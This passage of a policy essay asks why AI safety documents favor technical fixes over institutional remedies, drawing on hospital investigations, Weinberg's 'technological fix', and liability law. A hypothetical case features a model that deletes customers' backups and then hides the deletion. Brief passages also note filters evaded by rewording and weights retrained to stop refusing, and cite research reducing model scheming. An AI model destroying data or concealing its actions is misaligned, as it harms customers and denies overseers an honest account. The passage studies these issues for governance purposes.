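This rule selects hazards by their remedy, so every hazard in the framework has a possible technical remedy. The writers state the exclusion openly, so it isn't a mismatch, but the rule also affects how they describe the hazards they include. Someone who makes a deepfake of a colleague has a motive, and the site that hosts it may earn money from it, yet the writers call the missing guardrail the root cause. They also exclude digital addiction, which should qualify under their rule because a new version of a companion app could conceivably be less addictive.

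Aggarwal and colleagues appear to have chosen this scope themselves. If so, it doesn't explain their remedies, because we still need to know why they chose it. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach is a better example of an external limit, since OpenAI had to agree to its scope. Domino and Weedon point out that the investigation excluded governance but still described several human design decisions that contributed to the breach.

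The limited-mandate explanation would be weaker if assessors who were free to recommend anything still offered only technical remedies for social causes. Company frameworks come close to this case. OpenAI decides what goes into its own framework, apart from what the law requires, so a limited mandate can't explain much of what OpenAI leaves out.

Companies may also leave out institutional remedies because they can't enact them. The Swedish figures are consistent with this explanation, since a head of department can rewrite a local procedure but can't tell a drug company what to do. Assessors in that position should prescribe every remedy they can enact and refer the rest to somebody else. Anthropic does roughly this when it separates its own plans from its recommendations to the industry.

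Lack of power over social causes is probably not the main reason assessors prescribe technical remedies. Companies set their own bonuses, growth targets and launch dates, yet Anthropic's governance commitments don't address them. Lack of power is also a less convincing explanation for a large company than for a hospital department, because a large company can lobby for a law or even draft one.

### Training and measurement

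The people who write AI risk documents are often computer scientists, whose training may affect which remedies they think of. In 2019, the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and colleagues described five "abstraction traps" in research on fair machine learning. Abstraction means treating part of a system as a box with defined inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. It makes hard problems manageable, but it can go wrong in these ways:

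- **Framing:** leaving out people or institutions that affect the outcome. A lending model may treat two groups equally while loan officers overrule it for only one of them.
- **Portability:** moving a solution to a setting where it no longer fits.
- **Formalism:** reducing a contested idea, such as fairness, to a formula.
- **Ripple effects:** overlooking how a new technology changes the behavior of the people around it.
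- **Solutionism:** forgetting that the best remedy may involve no technology.

The solutionism trap is closest to this question, but the framing trap may do more harm because a cause outside the frame gets no remedy at all.

In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) apply the traps to AI safety, fair machine learning and research on machines that work with people. They find that AI safety researchers largely treat value alignment as a technical problem, in which an agent has to work out what a person wants. That problem leaves out the employer who decides what the agent is for. Andrus and colleagues argue that researchers can skillfully avoid the traps in their technical work and still put off the social questions. They note that most ethics courses for computer scientists are for undergraduates, although graduate students go on to do the research. They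 propose including practical work on public problems in graduate training.

If assessors' training influences their choice of remedy, lawyers or sociologists should propose more institutional remedies than engineers when both groups study the same incident with the same mandate. Andrus and colleagues didn't run that comparison. Their evidence is a history of the three fields, which shows more clearly what researchers chose to study than why. They also found that fairness researchers had become willing to discuss whether some uses of technology, such as facial recognition by the police, might be undesirable altogether, so the habit of proposing technical remedies can change.

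The English study is the best evidence that training investigators isn't enough to change what they recommend. Its investigators thought in terms of whole systems but still mostly recommended policies and training courses. Their knowledge may have improved the diagnosis, but the remedies still had to be acceptable to the people receiving the recommendations.

A related explanation is that technical remedies are easier to measure. A developer can test a new filter on 10,000 prompts overnight and report how many dangerous answers got through, but it can't rerun last year with different bonuses and compare the results. A measurable remedy is easier to defend to a manager and easier to improve. OpenAI tracks a harm under its Preparedness Framework only if the harm is measurable, and Aggarwal and colleagues call the systemic risks they exclude "ill-defined". One recipient in the English study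 complained that the investigators hadn't measured the size of the problem or the cost.

If assessors neglect social causes because they are hard to measure, they should pay more attention to the ones that are easy to count. A company knows how many days it moved a launch forward, how many alerts its staff dismissed, and how much of an executive's bonus depends on revenue. These figures would take less work to report than most model evaluations, but safety documents don't generally include them. Assessors also cover technical hazards that they can't measure well. Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can accurately estimate the probability of many AI harms, yet they include plenty of them. Difficulty of measurement probably does hold back work on slow, diffuse harms such as a loss of trust in elections, but it doesn't explain why safety documents generally omit executive bonuses.

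### Money and liability

The first explanation critics usually give is commercial interest. A filter lets a company keep selling the product, while a slower launch or a different business model may reduce its revenue. Domino and Weedon add that words such as "mitigations" and "safeguards" focus attention on technical solutions and on reducing corporate risk. They also suggest that companies' lists of risks can influence which risks everyone else takes seriously. Their argument is about language, and they don't measure how much influence that language has.

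If commercial interest explains the choice of remedies, companies should favor cheap ones, whether or not they are technical. A company would prefer a staff training course to a filter that annoys paying customers, and it would resist a technical remedy that delayed a product by a year. Expensive organizational remedies that a company adopts voluntarily count against this explanation. OpenAI paused part of its training after the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models. But OpenAI was responding to a serious and very public failure, and both companies may have expected inaction to be more expensive.

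Commercial interest also can't explain why a panel of academics with nothing to sell would favor technical remedies, although AI developers contribute staff to some of these assessments.

Fear of legal liability is another motive. A company might be willing to change how it makes decisions but afraid to write down why it needed to. American evidence law gives companies a reason to describe the repair and leave out the fault. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally prevents plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove negligence, but many courts don't extend that protection to a company's own analysis of what went wrong.

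If fear of lawsuits shaped these reports, we would expect long lists of fixes and short accounts of the decisions behind the failure. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach fits this pattern. It lists 34 measures and contains very little on why staff let the test continue. But a company that hadn't finished reviewing those decisions would publish the same thing, and OpenAI said its review was continuing. In the same month that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed it, OpenAI also admitted that weaknesses in how it escalated warnings had contributed to the breach. A company acting mainly out of fear of lawsuits would probably not have published that admission.

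The English investigators aim only to learn and don't assign blame or liability, but their recommendations were still weak, so removing legal consequences is unlikely to be enough to produce stronger ones. Fear of liability also remained, with one recipient describing each new recommendation as "another thing you're liable for", although the investigators couldn't enforce any of them. For AI, a good test would compare incident reports that are legally protected from use in court with reports that aren't. If the protected reports discussed managers' decisions no more often, legal exposure would look much less important.

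### When others have to act too

Sometimes an assessor could take a step alone but has little reason to, because the step works only if others take it too. Delaying a dangerous model during a race is an example. If this explanation is right, we would expect assessors to make conditional promises, appeal to the industry, and request rules that bind everyone, and Anthropic does all three in its safety policy.

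Coordination can fail inside a single organization too. A manager at the Swedish hospital said that investigations involving many departments tended to produce no results, and asked, "Who takes the responsibility?" An English investigator reported spending half their time trying to work out whom to contact in some of the big national bodies. An assessor who can't find anyone to carry out a remedy may well replace it with one that needs only one team.

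This explanation fails for steps that would work even if no other company took them, such as publishing the reason for bringing a launch forward. Also, if companies hold back mainly because they can't act alone, they should want a strict law for everybody, and the rules they propose to legislators should go further than their own promises.

### Do companies propose the missing remedies elsewhere?

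A more generous reading of company safety documents is that companies propose social remedies elsewhere. Safety staff write frameworks and incident reports, while the company proposes laws and taxes in its policy papers. This defense holds only if the policy papers address the causes missing from the safety documents and the company puts some effort into getting the proposals adopted.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposes more than filters. According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, OpenAI suggests a public wealth fund that would pay citizens returns from AI-driven growth, higher taxes on top earners' capital gains, and trials of a 32-hour week at full pay. It also calls for audits of the most advanced models, rules for government use of AI, and a designated authority where companies would report incidents and near misses. OpenAI warns that the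 economic gains could concentrate in a few firms like itself.

So people at OpenAI have thought about institutional remedies. Goldman (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a ‘New Deal’* that the company's global affairs team wrote the paper. This supports a modest version of the training explanation, in which the company employs people who know about tax and law but has them write documents other than risk assessments.

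The proposals do less to address the causes missing from OpenAI's safety documents. Those The Decoder describes wouldn't directly change what OpenAI gains from releasing early or from keeping users in long conversations. The one that comes closest would use insurance, standards and government purchasing to make companies compete on safety. OpenAI also recommends corporate structures such as the public benefit corporation, along with commitments to long-term charitable giving. It already has that legal form and a large foundation, so it would have to change little to follow the recommendation.

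OpenAI describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" and has offered research grants of up to $100,000 to develop them. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told Goldman that the paper was a real improvement and that its ideas on auditing and incident reporting were good. But he also pointed to Leading the Future, a political committee that lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has been the committee's biggest donor, and Goldman reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, is considered a force behind it. The committee worked against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's AI safety law. *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'* (Nemitz, 2026) makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill.

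An executive's donation isn't company policy, and a company can support audits while opposing a particular bill that requires them. But it's hard to believe that the support is sincere when the political money goes toward opposing politicians who pass such laws.

Anthropic went further than OpenAI by drafting a bill. In June 2026, it published its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), which combines duties for developers with public investment in societal resilience. The framework called for mandatory independent testing and for government power to block or delay deployments that pose catastrophic risks (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic then based its confidential draft bill for members of Congress on these ideas, and Politico published the draft on October 16.

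The draft bill would let the government suspend a model only in narrow cases, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would first have to persuade a federal court. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

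Many safety advocates prefer the FRONTIER Act, which representatives from both parties introduced in July, to Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, credits Anthropic's draft with better provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research. But he objects that the draft would let evaluators certify themselves, with no license or federal standard. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators would then compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

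Anthropic's draft bill counts against the idea that companies hold back only because they can't act alone. The bill would also bind Anthropic's rivals, so fear of falling behind them can't explain why the bill makes it so hard to block a dangerous model. Hashim thinks business interests won out over safety. But Anthropic also has good reason to fear arbitrary government power, after the Defense Department blacklisted it and the government suspended Fable 5 without giving details. An author can leave out an institutional remedy because they distrust the institution, a reason none of the seven explanations covers.

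That distrust explains why the draft involves a court, but not everything it tells the judge to consider. The judge would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin points out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. A company worried about officials abusing their power could have included both kinds of harm, since an independent judge would weigh them.

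*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said that the draft bill doesn't contain everything the company wants. He promised to revise the section on state laws and said that the standard for blocking a model mustn't be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He also said that some ideas, such as Amodei's on slowing the pace of AI, were too new for the company to know whether they could become law. Mowshowitz isn't persuaded. He argues that the government should be able to stop a model first and defend the decision in court soon afterward, because some mistakes with advanced AI may be impossible to undo.

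The generous reading is therefore partly right about Anthropic, which proposed binding institutional remedies and put real work into them. But the draft doesn't restrain the race, the social cause Anthropic describes most clearly in its safety policy.

### Which explanations fit companies and governments

Nearly all of the seven explanations predict technical remedies, so finding another filter in a document does little to show which explanation is right. A measure on which they disagree is more useful evidence, such as a promise not to tie executives' bonuses to launch dates. A company has the authority to make this promise, the figures already exist, and the promise would work to some extent whatever rivals did. Anthropic's safety policy contains no such promise, and OpenAI's two safety frameworks don't appear to either.

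| Explanation | Would it explain silence about bonuses? | Fit for companies | Fit for governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited mandate | No, companies largely set their own scope | Weak | Strong for expert panels |
| Power only over one's own product | No | Explains missing laws only | Weak for lawmakers, stronger for advisers |
| Writers' training | Partly, if safety researchers choose the topics | Moderate | Moderate for scientific reports |
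| Ease of measurement | No | Moderate for diffuse harms | Moderate for diffuse harms |
| Commercial interest | Yes | Strong | Weak, though states want successful AI firms |
| Legal exposure | Yes, if the promise looks like an admission | Plausible, with little direct evidence | Weak when assessing others |
| Others must act too | Mostly no | Explains conditional promises | Strong across borders |

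By this test, commercial interest best explains why companies prescribe technical remedies, but the test has limits. A company may have an unpublished rule against tying bonuses to launches, or may never have tied them. The writers may also not have thought of including such a rule, which would support training as the explanation. Regulators could find out by asking companies for their bonus rules and earlier drafts of their frameworks. If a safety team had proposed including the rule and executives had removed it, training would be a poor explanation.

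In government assessments, the hardest explanations to separate are the assessors' mandate and their training. The British MPs were free to recommend anything, and they called for institutional remedies for all ten gaps they found. The international report made no recommendations, and much of what it described was technical. Its writers were also mostly scientists rather than politicians, so either mandate or training could explain the difference. Governments could learn more by asking the same scientists for a separate set of recommendations and explicitly allowing them to cover laws and liability.

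## When is a technical remedy the right answer to a social failure?

A filter may be the best remedy available even if a company chooses it because it is cheaper than delaying a launch. Engineers have long argued that changing a machine is easier than changing the people who use it, and safety experts in many industries agree, but it is hard to tell when this argument applies.

### Weinberg's technological fix

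The argument's best-known advocate was the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an American nuclear research center. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) reasoned that a social problem exists because many individuals behave harmfully. Solving it by law or persuasion requires changing all their decisions, while a technical project requires far fewer decisions. For example, once President Roosevelt had chosen to pursue atomic energy, setting up the project to build the bomb was relatively simple.

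Weinberg used the term "technological fix" for a remedy that works without changing people's motives. One of his examples was contraception. A woman who takes the pill has to stay motivated every day, while an intrauterine device requires only one decision. Some persuasion is still needed for her to accept the device, but much less.

Engineers were making this argument decades before Weinberg named it. Howard Scott, an American who campaigned for rule by engineers, had a favorite story about streetcars, which Johnston (2018) recounts in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*. In the story, passengers kept falling from the crowded outside platforms. Laws, policing and public education didn't stop this, so engineers built cars without platforms.

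An AI filter is attractive for the same reason. A developer can change one model, but it can't persuade every one of its hundreds of millions of users not to want a weapon.

Weinberg acknowledged that technological fixes tend to be "incomplete and metastable", meaning that they hold until something disturbs them, and that they can replace one social problem with another. He thought the hydrogen bomb had reduced the danger of a major war by making it suicidal, but he called the resulting peace terribly fragile. He concluded that technology would never replace social change, though it could "buy time" for it. Some of the fixes he favored also worked less well than he expected. According to Johnston, he thought cigarette filters were obviously better than laws or health campaigns. But smokers compensated by inhaling more deeply, and the filters did little to protect them.

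### The charge of solutionism

Critics later called excessive faith in such fixes "solutionism". In his 2013 book *To Save Everything, Click Here*, the writer Evgeny Morozov argues that solutionists define a problem to suit the tools they have, so they can succeed at something nobody needed. Online courses in which students grade one another may work well if education means passing on facts, but not if it means learning to think critically. Similarly, a company that defines dependence on a chatbot as a lack of break reminders can quickly solve that problem by adding them, even if users remain dependent.

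*The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) applies the criticism to discriminatory algorithms. Green argues that computer scientists often respond with a narrow mathematical definition of fairness and leave in place the social conditions that cause much of the harm.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that most AI safety research tries to make models more reliable or better aligned, or adds rituals such as audits that nobody has shown to work, even though disasters usually grow out of rushed work, bad incentives and ignored warnings. In one of their cases, the Boeing 737 MAX, business pressure led the company to suppress safety work on a new flight system. But they still see a role for engineering. They write that designing a system so that a hazard doesn't exist is better than controlling the hazard, and complain that AI developers pay too little attention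 to this kind of design.

Both sides cite Ralph Nader, the car safety campaigner. Weinberg praised Nader's observation that safer cars would reduce deaths faster than teaching people to drive carefully. Kroll and colleagues, whose paper's title echoes Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, cite him for treating responsibility for car safety as spread across society. These readings are compatible because the remedy was technical for drivers and institutional for carmakers. Seat belts protect people without making them better drivers, but carmakers had to install them, and in 1966 Congress gave the federal government the power to set safety standards for cars.

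### Three rules for a fix that works

In 2008, the policy scholars Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed three rules for recognizing problems that technology can fix. Pielke, in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, gives their wording:

1. The technology must "largely embody the cause-effect relationship connecting problem to solution".
2. People must be able to assess its effects using "relatively unambiguous or uncontroversial criteria".
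3. Research is most likely to help decisively when it improves "a standardized technical core that already exists".

Vaccination satisfies all three. A vaccine does almost everything needed to prevent the disease, so it works even in an American health system that Sarewitz and Nelson called "notoriously dysfunctional". Its success is easy to see, since the United States had almost 58,000 cases of polio in a single year in the early 1950s and none in 2000. And researchers have been improving vaccines for more than two centuries.

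Their contrasting example is the teaching of reading. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* reports their view that no method has stayed dominant for long and that there is no convincing evidence of improvement, even over a century. Unlike a vaccine, which contains its own effect, a reading method has to work through training, incentives and organizations, where progress is much harder.

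The second rule has a precedent in Weinberg's 1966 lecture *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, where he pointed out that a rocket either reaches orbit or blows up on the launch pad, but nobody can say exactly when a city has been renewed.

The rules predict where research will produce results quickly. They don't imply that a social remedy will succeed wherever a technical one fails, and a century of reading lessons suggests that sometimes nothing works very well. Sarewitz and Nelson also thought a good fix lets people keep their different values and interests. That makes it easier to adopt, but it won't satisfy anyone who wants the behavior itself to change. For example, someone who objects to a company profiting from loneliness will still object after it installs an effective filter.

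### Why safety experts rank barriers above training

Workplace safety experts prefer some technical remedies for a different reason. They rank remedies roughly like this, from strongest to weakest:

1. Eliminate the hazard.
2. Substitute something less dangerous.
3. Use an engineering control, such as a guard on a saw.
4. Change procedures or train people.
5. Give people protective equipment.

*Fall prevention through a systems approach* explains that the first three rank highest because they work "without significant human interaction". A guard protects a worker who is tired, new or in a hurry, while a safety course helps only if the worker remembers it at the right moment.

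Many researchers who study hospitals use a simpler scale from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Strong remedies include forcing functions, which make a wrong action impossible or very difficult, along with standardized equipment, simpler processes and visible involvement by leaders. Checklists, extra staff and most software changes are medium. Training, new policies and warnings are weak. The scale doesn't simply rank technology above organization, since it places leaders' involvement above most software changes.

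Healthcare also uses rankings like this scale with minimal evidence that they predict what works, as *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) points out. *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* (Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods, 2017), which studied the remedies that clinical teams in four English hospitals proposed, also cautions against simply importing industrial methods.

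### What hospitals recommend

If the ranking is roughly right, hospitals mostly choose the wrong remedies. Lea and colleagues gathered 4,579 recommendations from ten studies of hospital investigations and could rank 3,262 of them. *Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020) covers every investigation of a serious incident in Hong Kong's public hospitals over two years. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) covers 300 Australian investigations.

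| Study | Recommendations ranked | Strong | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lea and colleagues | 3,262 | 7% | 28% | 65% |
| Kwok and colleagues | 760 | 2% | 15% | 82% |
| Bowditch and colleagues | 1,314 ratings | 6% | 51% | 43% |

These three results aren't independent, because the review by Lea and colleagues includes the Hong Kong recommendations. The Australian researchers also gave some recommendations more than one rating. Still, strong remedies are rare in all three, and forcing functions are even rarer, with only 16 in the review by Lea and colleagues.

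The Hong Kong study shows how poorly remedies can match causes. Education and training accounted for 17 percent of the root causes investigators named but 61 percent of their recommendations. In one case, a patient got the wrong dose of an antibiotic partly because a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist had communicated unclearly. The investigators didn't establish what had been unclear, but they recommended discussing the incident at a training forum and a nurses' meeting.

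In almost every Australian report, the investigators said they had used systems thinking, which means looking for causes throughout an organization. Yet 47 percent of the causes they named concerned the people involved, and in 32 investigations they named no other kind of cause.

Researchers criticize hospitals for prescribing too few engineered changes, while critics of AI safety say its experts prescribe too many. Both criticisms can be right if assessors in each field choose the remedies that are easiest to carry out.

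The ranking is also much less reliable when somebody would gain from defeating the remedy, because it is designed for people who are tired, careless or badly informed. A nurse who gives the wrong dose does so by mistake, so nobody is trying to get around a barrier that stops her. Someone who wants a weapon will try to get past a filter, and a company that is losing customers may want to loosen it.

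### Is an AI safeguard a barrier?

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) applies a similar ranking to AI. The engineering standard it borrows puts safe design first, then guards, then information for users. The paper orders AI remedies from changes to training data, through changes to the model and the system around it, to measures in the wider world. This order makes sense for accidents, but it puts laws near the end, even though a filter may stay in place because a law requires it.

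An AI safeguard can fail in three ways that matter less for a saw guard. People can evade it by rewording a request, as sophisticated attackers often do. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove it by retraining the model to stop refusing. The owner can also turn it off, as OpenAI does when it tests how well its models can hack.

Safeguards trained into a model are harder to switch off than a separate filter, but they still leave some risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. That is a large improvement, but a 1 percent rate would still mean 10,000 cases of scheming in a million tasks. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data comes closer to eliminating the hazard, since users can't extract what the model never learned.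 This works only if the model can't easily find the knowledge elsewhere or work it out.

A factory owner can remove the guard from a saw, just as an AI company can loosen its filter. But the law usually requires the guard, and an inspector can see whether it's there, while outsiders generally can't see whether a company has loosened its filter.

A technical remedy may be the right answer when its strength comes from limiting who can weaken a safeguard. One of the few strong remedies in the Australian study was of this kind. A hospital's electronic records set the criteria for calling emergency help to a patient, and the recommendation was to alter the form so that nobody could change those criteria without authorization from a fairly senior doctor. An AI company could similarly build a filter that nobody can loosen without approval from someone who isn't responsible for revenue. The approval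 would be a stronger safeguard if that person worked for a regulator, because the chief executive couldn't replace them.

### Applying the rules to four AI hazards

Sarewitz and Nelson's rules don't cover whether the owner of a fix can remove it, perhaps because a vaccinated child stays vaccinated even if the clinic closes. For AI, we need to ask that too. Adding a question is consistent with Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016), who interpret the rules as a screening step within a longer process of choosing technologies and policies.

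| Technical remedy | Contains the cause and effect? | Agreed measure of success? | Existing technical core? | Would its owner want to remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters against help with biological weapons | Largely, for one model | Mostly | Yes | Rarely |
| Training against flattery | Partly | Partly | Yes | Sometimes |
| Software limits on state surveillance | No | No | Only for access controls and logs | Often |
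| Safeguards as a cure for a race | No | No | No | Yes, when behind |

Blocking a model's dangerous answers about biological weapons is enough to stop that model from helping with an attack, because it can contribute only through what it produces. The filter doesn't change anyone's wish to kill. Testers can count the dangerous answers that get through, though biologists may complain about the harmless ones it blocks. Nobody can count the attacks it prevents. Pielke notes a similar problem with vaccines, since people who have never seen polio may doubt that they need one.

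Commercial pressure to drop these filters is also weak, since hardly any paying customers want a biological weapon. That probably helps explain why Anthropic promises to keep them whatever its rivals do. The main gap is that an attacker can switch to a model with no filter, so even this remedy would work better with a rule that covers every developer.

Changes in training can make a model flatter users, as the GPT-4o update showed, and retraining acts directly on that tendency. But people don't fully agree on what counts as flattery. Someone grieving may need comfort more than an accurate list of their mistakes, and the clinicians who graded ChatGPT's responses sometimes disagreed. Users may also prefer a model that flatters them, which gives its owner a reason to let the flattery return. Retraining is worth doing, but it needs to be combined with an organizational remedy, such as letting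 testers block the launch of a model that users like.

A filter can't determine whether a state surveillance search is justified, and officials and their critics disagree about which searches are. Access controls and tamper-proof logs are mature technologies, but they should support a legal remedy, such as inspection by a court, because an agency can otherwise remove software that it controls.

When developers are racing each other, no change to one model removes its developer's reason to hurry. The hydrogen bomb, Weinberg's example of a technical remedy for war, did restrain rivals without improving their characters, because each leader could see that starting a war might mean dying in it. A developer that rushes a release, by contrast, can expect revenue while other people bear much of the risk.

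Technology could still make the race less dangerous by making safety cheap. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation* describes a similar argument about climate change: if clean energy became cheaper than fossil fuel, every country would want it and they would have no burden to fight over. Likewise, a nearly free safeguard would be easy to keep during a race. Anthropic's promise to match rivals' better safeguards already depends on what those safeguards cost.

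The parallel is only partial, because some of the burden of safety is delay. A month of extra testing delays release by a month, even if the tests are cheap. If engineers cut the testing to a week, developers might use the time saved to check more carefully, but in a close race they would probably release sooner.

### Do partial fixes delay reform?

Morozov warns that quick fixes, by promising faster and cheaper results, "can easily undermine support" for more demanding reforms. *Expert Assessment* (2025), on AI's environmental risks, similarly says that technological promises can draw research money and political attention away from other solutions.

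According to Green, biologists who feared public control of genetic engineering met at Asilomar, California, in the 1970s. The organizers kept biological warfare and human genetic engineering off the agenda, and the biologists presented the rest as a technical problem that only they could credibly discuss. Green argues that technology companies now treat ethics the same way, and so hold off regulation.

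The usual answer is Weinberg's, that a technical fix gives people more time to address the underlying social problem. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) proposes a technical way to make models' output more diverse. It acknowledges the risk of solutionism but defends such work as "one lever among many".

Neither side has measured how often technical fixes delay reform. They don't always delay it. European lawmakers agreed to ban sexualized images like Grok's after X had announced technical measures. But that scandal was unusually public, and a fix for a less publicized harm might well have ended the discussion.

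Whether a technical remedy does more good than harm can depend on how much harm it prevents and how long it delays a social remedy. Suppose, for illustration, that a product harms 100 people a year, and a law that would cut this to 10 is five years away. A filter that prevents 60 percent of the harm spares 300 people over those five years. If the filter makes legislators complacent and they delay the law, each year of delay harms 40 people instead of 10, so it would take a ten-year delay to cancel the benefit. A filter that prevents only 20 percent of the harm spares 100 people over the five years, and each year of delay then harms 80 people instead of 10, so a delay of about a year and a half would cancel the benefit.

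The objection is therefore much stronger against weak fixes than good ones, and strongest when legislators mistake a weak fix for a good one. Companies could make that mistake less likely by publishing estimates of how much harm their safeguards miss. But a company that wants to avoid a law has a reason not to publish them, so legislators shouldn't rely on its figures alone.

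## Which remedies act on incentives and institutions, and do they work?

A legislator acting on a social cause has to know which decision to change and who could change it. Nancy Leveson explained a method for working this out in her 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World*. She treats an accident as a failure of control. A person or a piece of software was responsible for keeping something safe, and either gave a dangerous instruction or failed to give a necessary one, often because feedback was late, wrong or missing. Engineers have used the method on spacecraft, cars and medical devices, but they have applied this kind of safety engineering much less to advanced AI, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

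### Drawing who controls whom

In a simplified form, the method has five steps:

1. Name the harm to prevent and the hazard that could lead to it.
2. Draw everyone who has some control over the hazard, with arrows down for instructions and arrows up for feedback.
3. Look for unsafe instructions. Someone may fail to give a necessary instruction, give a dangerous one, give one at the wrong time, or end it too soon or too late.
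4. Ask what each person believed at the time, and what feedback would have corrected a false belief.
5. Write a requirement for each faulty link.

In a hypothetical case, a developer has announced a new model for March 3. On February 27, its safety team finds that the model sometimes deletes customers' backups and then hides the deletion. The team asks for three more weeks. The product chief, who gets a bonus if the model launches before April, decides that the problem is rare and releases the model on time. The board learns of the objection from a newspaper in May.

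The harm is lost data, and the hazard is a release that goes ahead while a serious objection is unresolved. A regulator is above the board, which controls the chief executive, who controls the product chief, who controls the launch. The safety team is outside this chain and can only advise. The product chief gave a dangerous instruction to launch, and nobody gave the necessary instruction to wait. The product chief believed the problem was rare because the safety team had only four days to study it and couldn't say how many customers it would affect.

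| Link | What went wrong | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Testers to product chief | Results came four days before the launch | Finish safety tests 30 days before any announced date |
| Safety team to product chief | The chief could ignore the advice | Someone with no stake in the launch must rule on a written objection first |
| Safety team to board | The board heard nothing | Send the objection to the board within a day, in the team's own words |
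| Board to product chief | The bonus rewarded an early launch | Don't tie any bonus to a launch date |
| Company to regulator | The regulator heard nothing and couldn't have acted | Report overruled objections, and give the regulator power to order a delay |
| Regulator to all developers | Rivals could launch after less testing | Set a minimum testing period for everyone |

The bonus is the easiest link to miss because it doesn't look like an instruction, but it showed the product chief what the board wanted more clearly than a safety policy would have. An assessor who looked only at the model would have recommended training it not to delete backups. That would be worth doing, but the product chief would still have the same bonus the next time an objection was unresolved.

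The method finds faulty links but doesn't give anyone a reason to repair them. A board that wants fast launches won't cancel a bonus for them just because a diagram shows that it creates a risk. The evidence for the method is also fairly indirect. Evaluations mostly compare how many dangerous scenarios engineers find with it and with older techniques, and finding more scenarios doesn't necessarily reduce accidents.

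Six remedies could repair some of these links from outside the company.

| Remedy | How it changes the decision | Who has to act | Evidence from AI | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability and design duties | Makes harm expensive for the developer | Legislators and courts | Almost none, as major cases are undecided | Mixed, from workplaces and medicine |
| Disclosure and whistleblower law | Gives outsiders feedback | Legislators, then employees | About a year of California's law | Mixed, from restaurants and corporate fraud |
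| Outside review | Checks the company's feedback | Developers or legislators | Several reviews with limited access | A strong experiment on pollution audits |
| Incident reports and investigation | Spreads lessons beyond one company | Legislators and an independent body | A few voluntary cases | Long experience in aviation |
| Agreed slowing | Reduces what a developer loses by waiting | Rival developers and several governments | None from an actual agreement | Partial parallels in genetics and the ozone layer |
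| Societal resilience | Limits the harm when control fails | Governments and organizations that use AI | Very little | Good, from natural disasters |

### Liability and design duties

Liability changes how much a developer gains from a risky release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that launching a month early earns a company $200 million but adds a 1 percent chance of an accident that would do $50 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $500 million. The company gains $200 million by rushing if it pays for none of the damage, but loses $300 million on average if it has to pay for all of it. With full liability, a sensible chief executive would therefore wait even if no one required it.

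The main objection to liability is that no company can pay more than it has. If this one is worth $10 billion, its expected payment is only $100 million, and rushing is profitable again. Liability is therefore weakest against the largest catastrophes. Legislators could require insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect the company before selling it a policy. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic. The company would then pay for the risk it took while it still has the money.

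A design duty sets a standard that a company has to meet before anyone is hurt. Europe's requirement for "reasonable safety measures" against sexualized images is one example. In 2024, California nearly adopted a much broader one, Senate Bill 1047, which would have required the largest developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. Even that bill lost liability provisions before it passed, and tech industry lobbying weakened it, according to Winshell (2025) in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

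Europe will soon have a stronger form of liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so people harmed by a defect won't have to prove that the developer was careless. The directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, so there are no results yet. The eight American states' lawsuits against OpenAI are also undecided.

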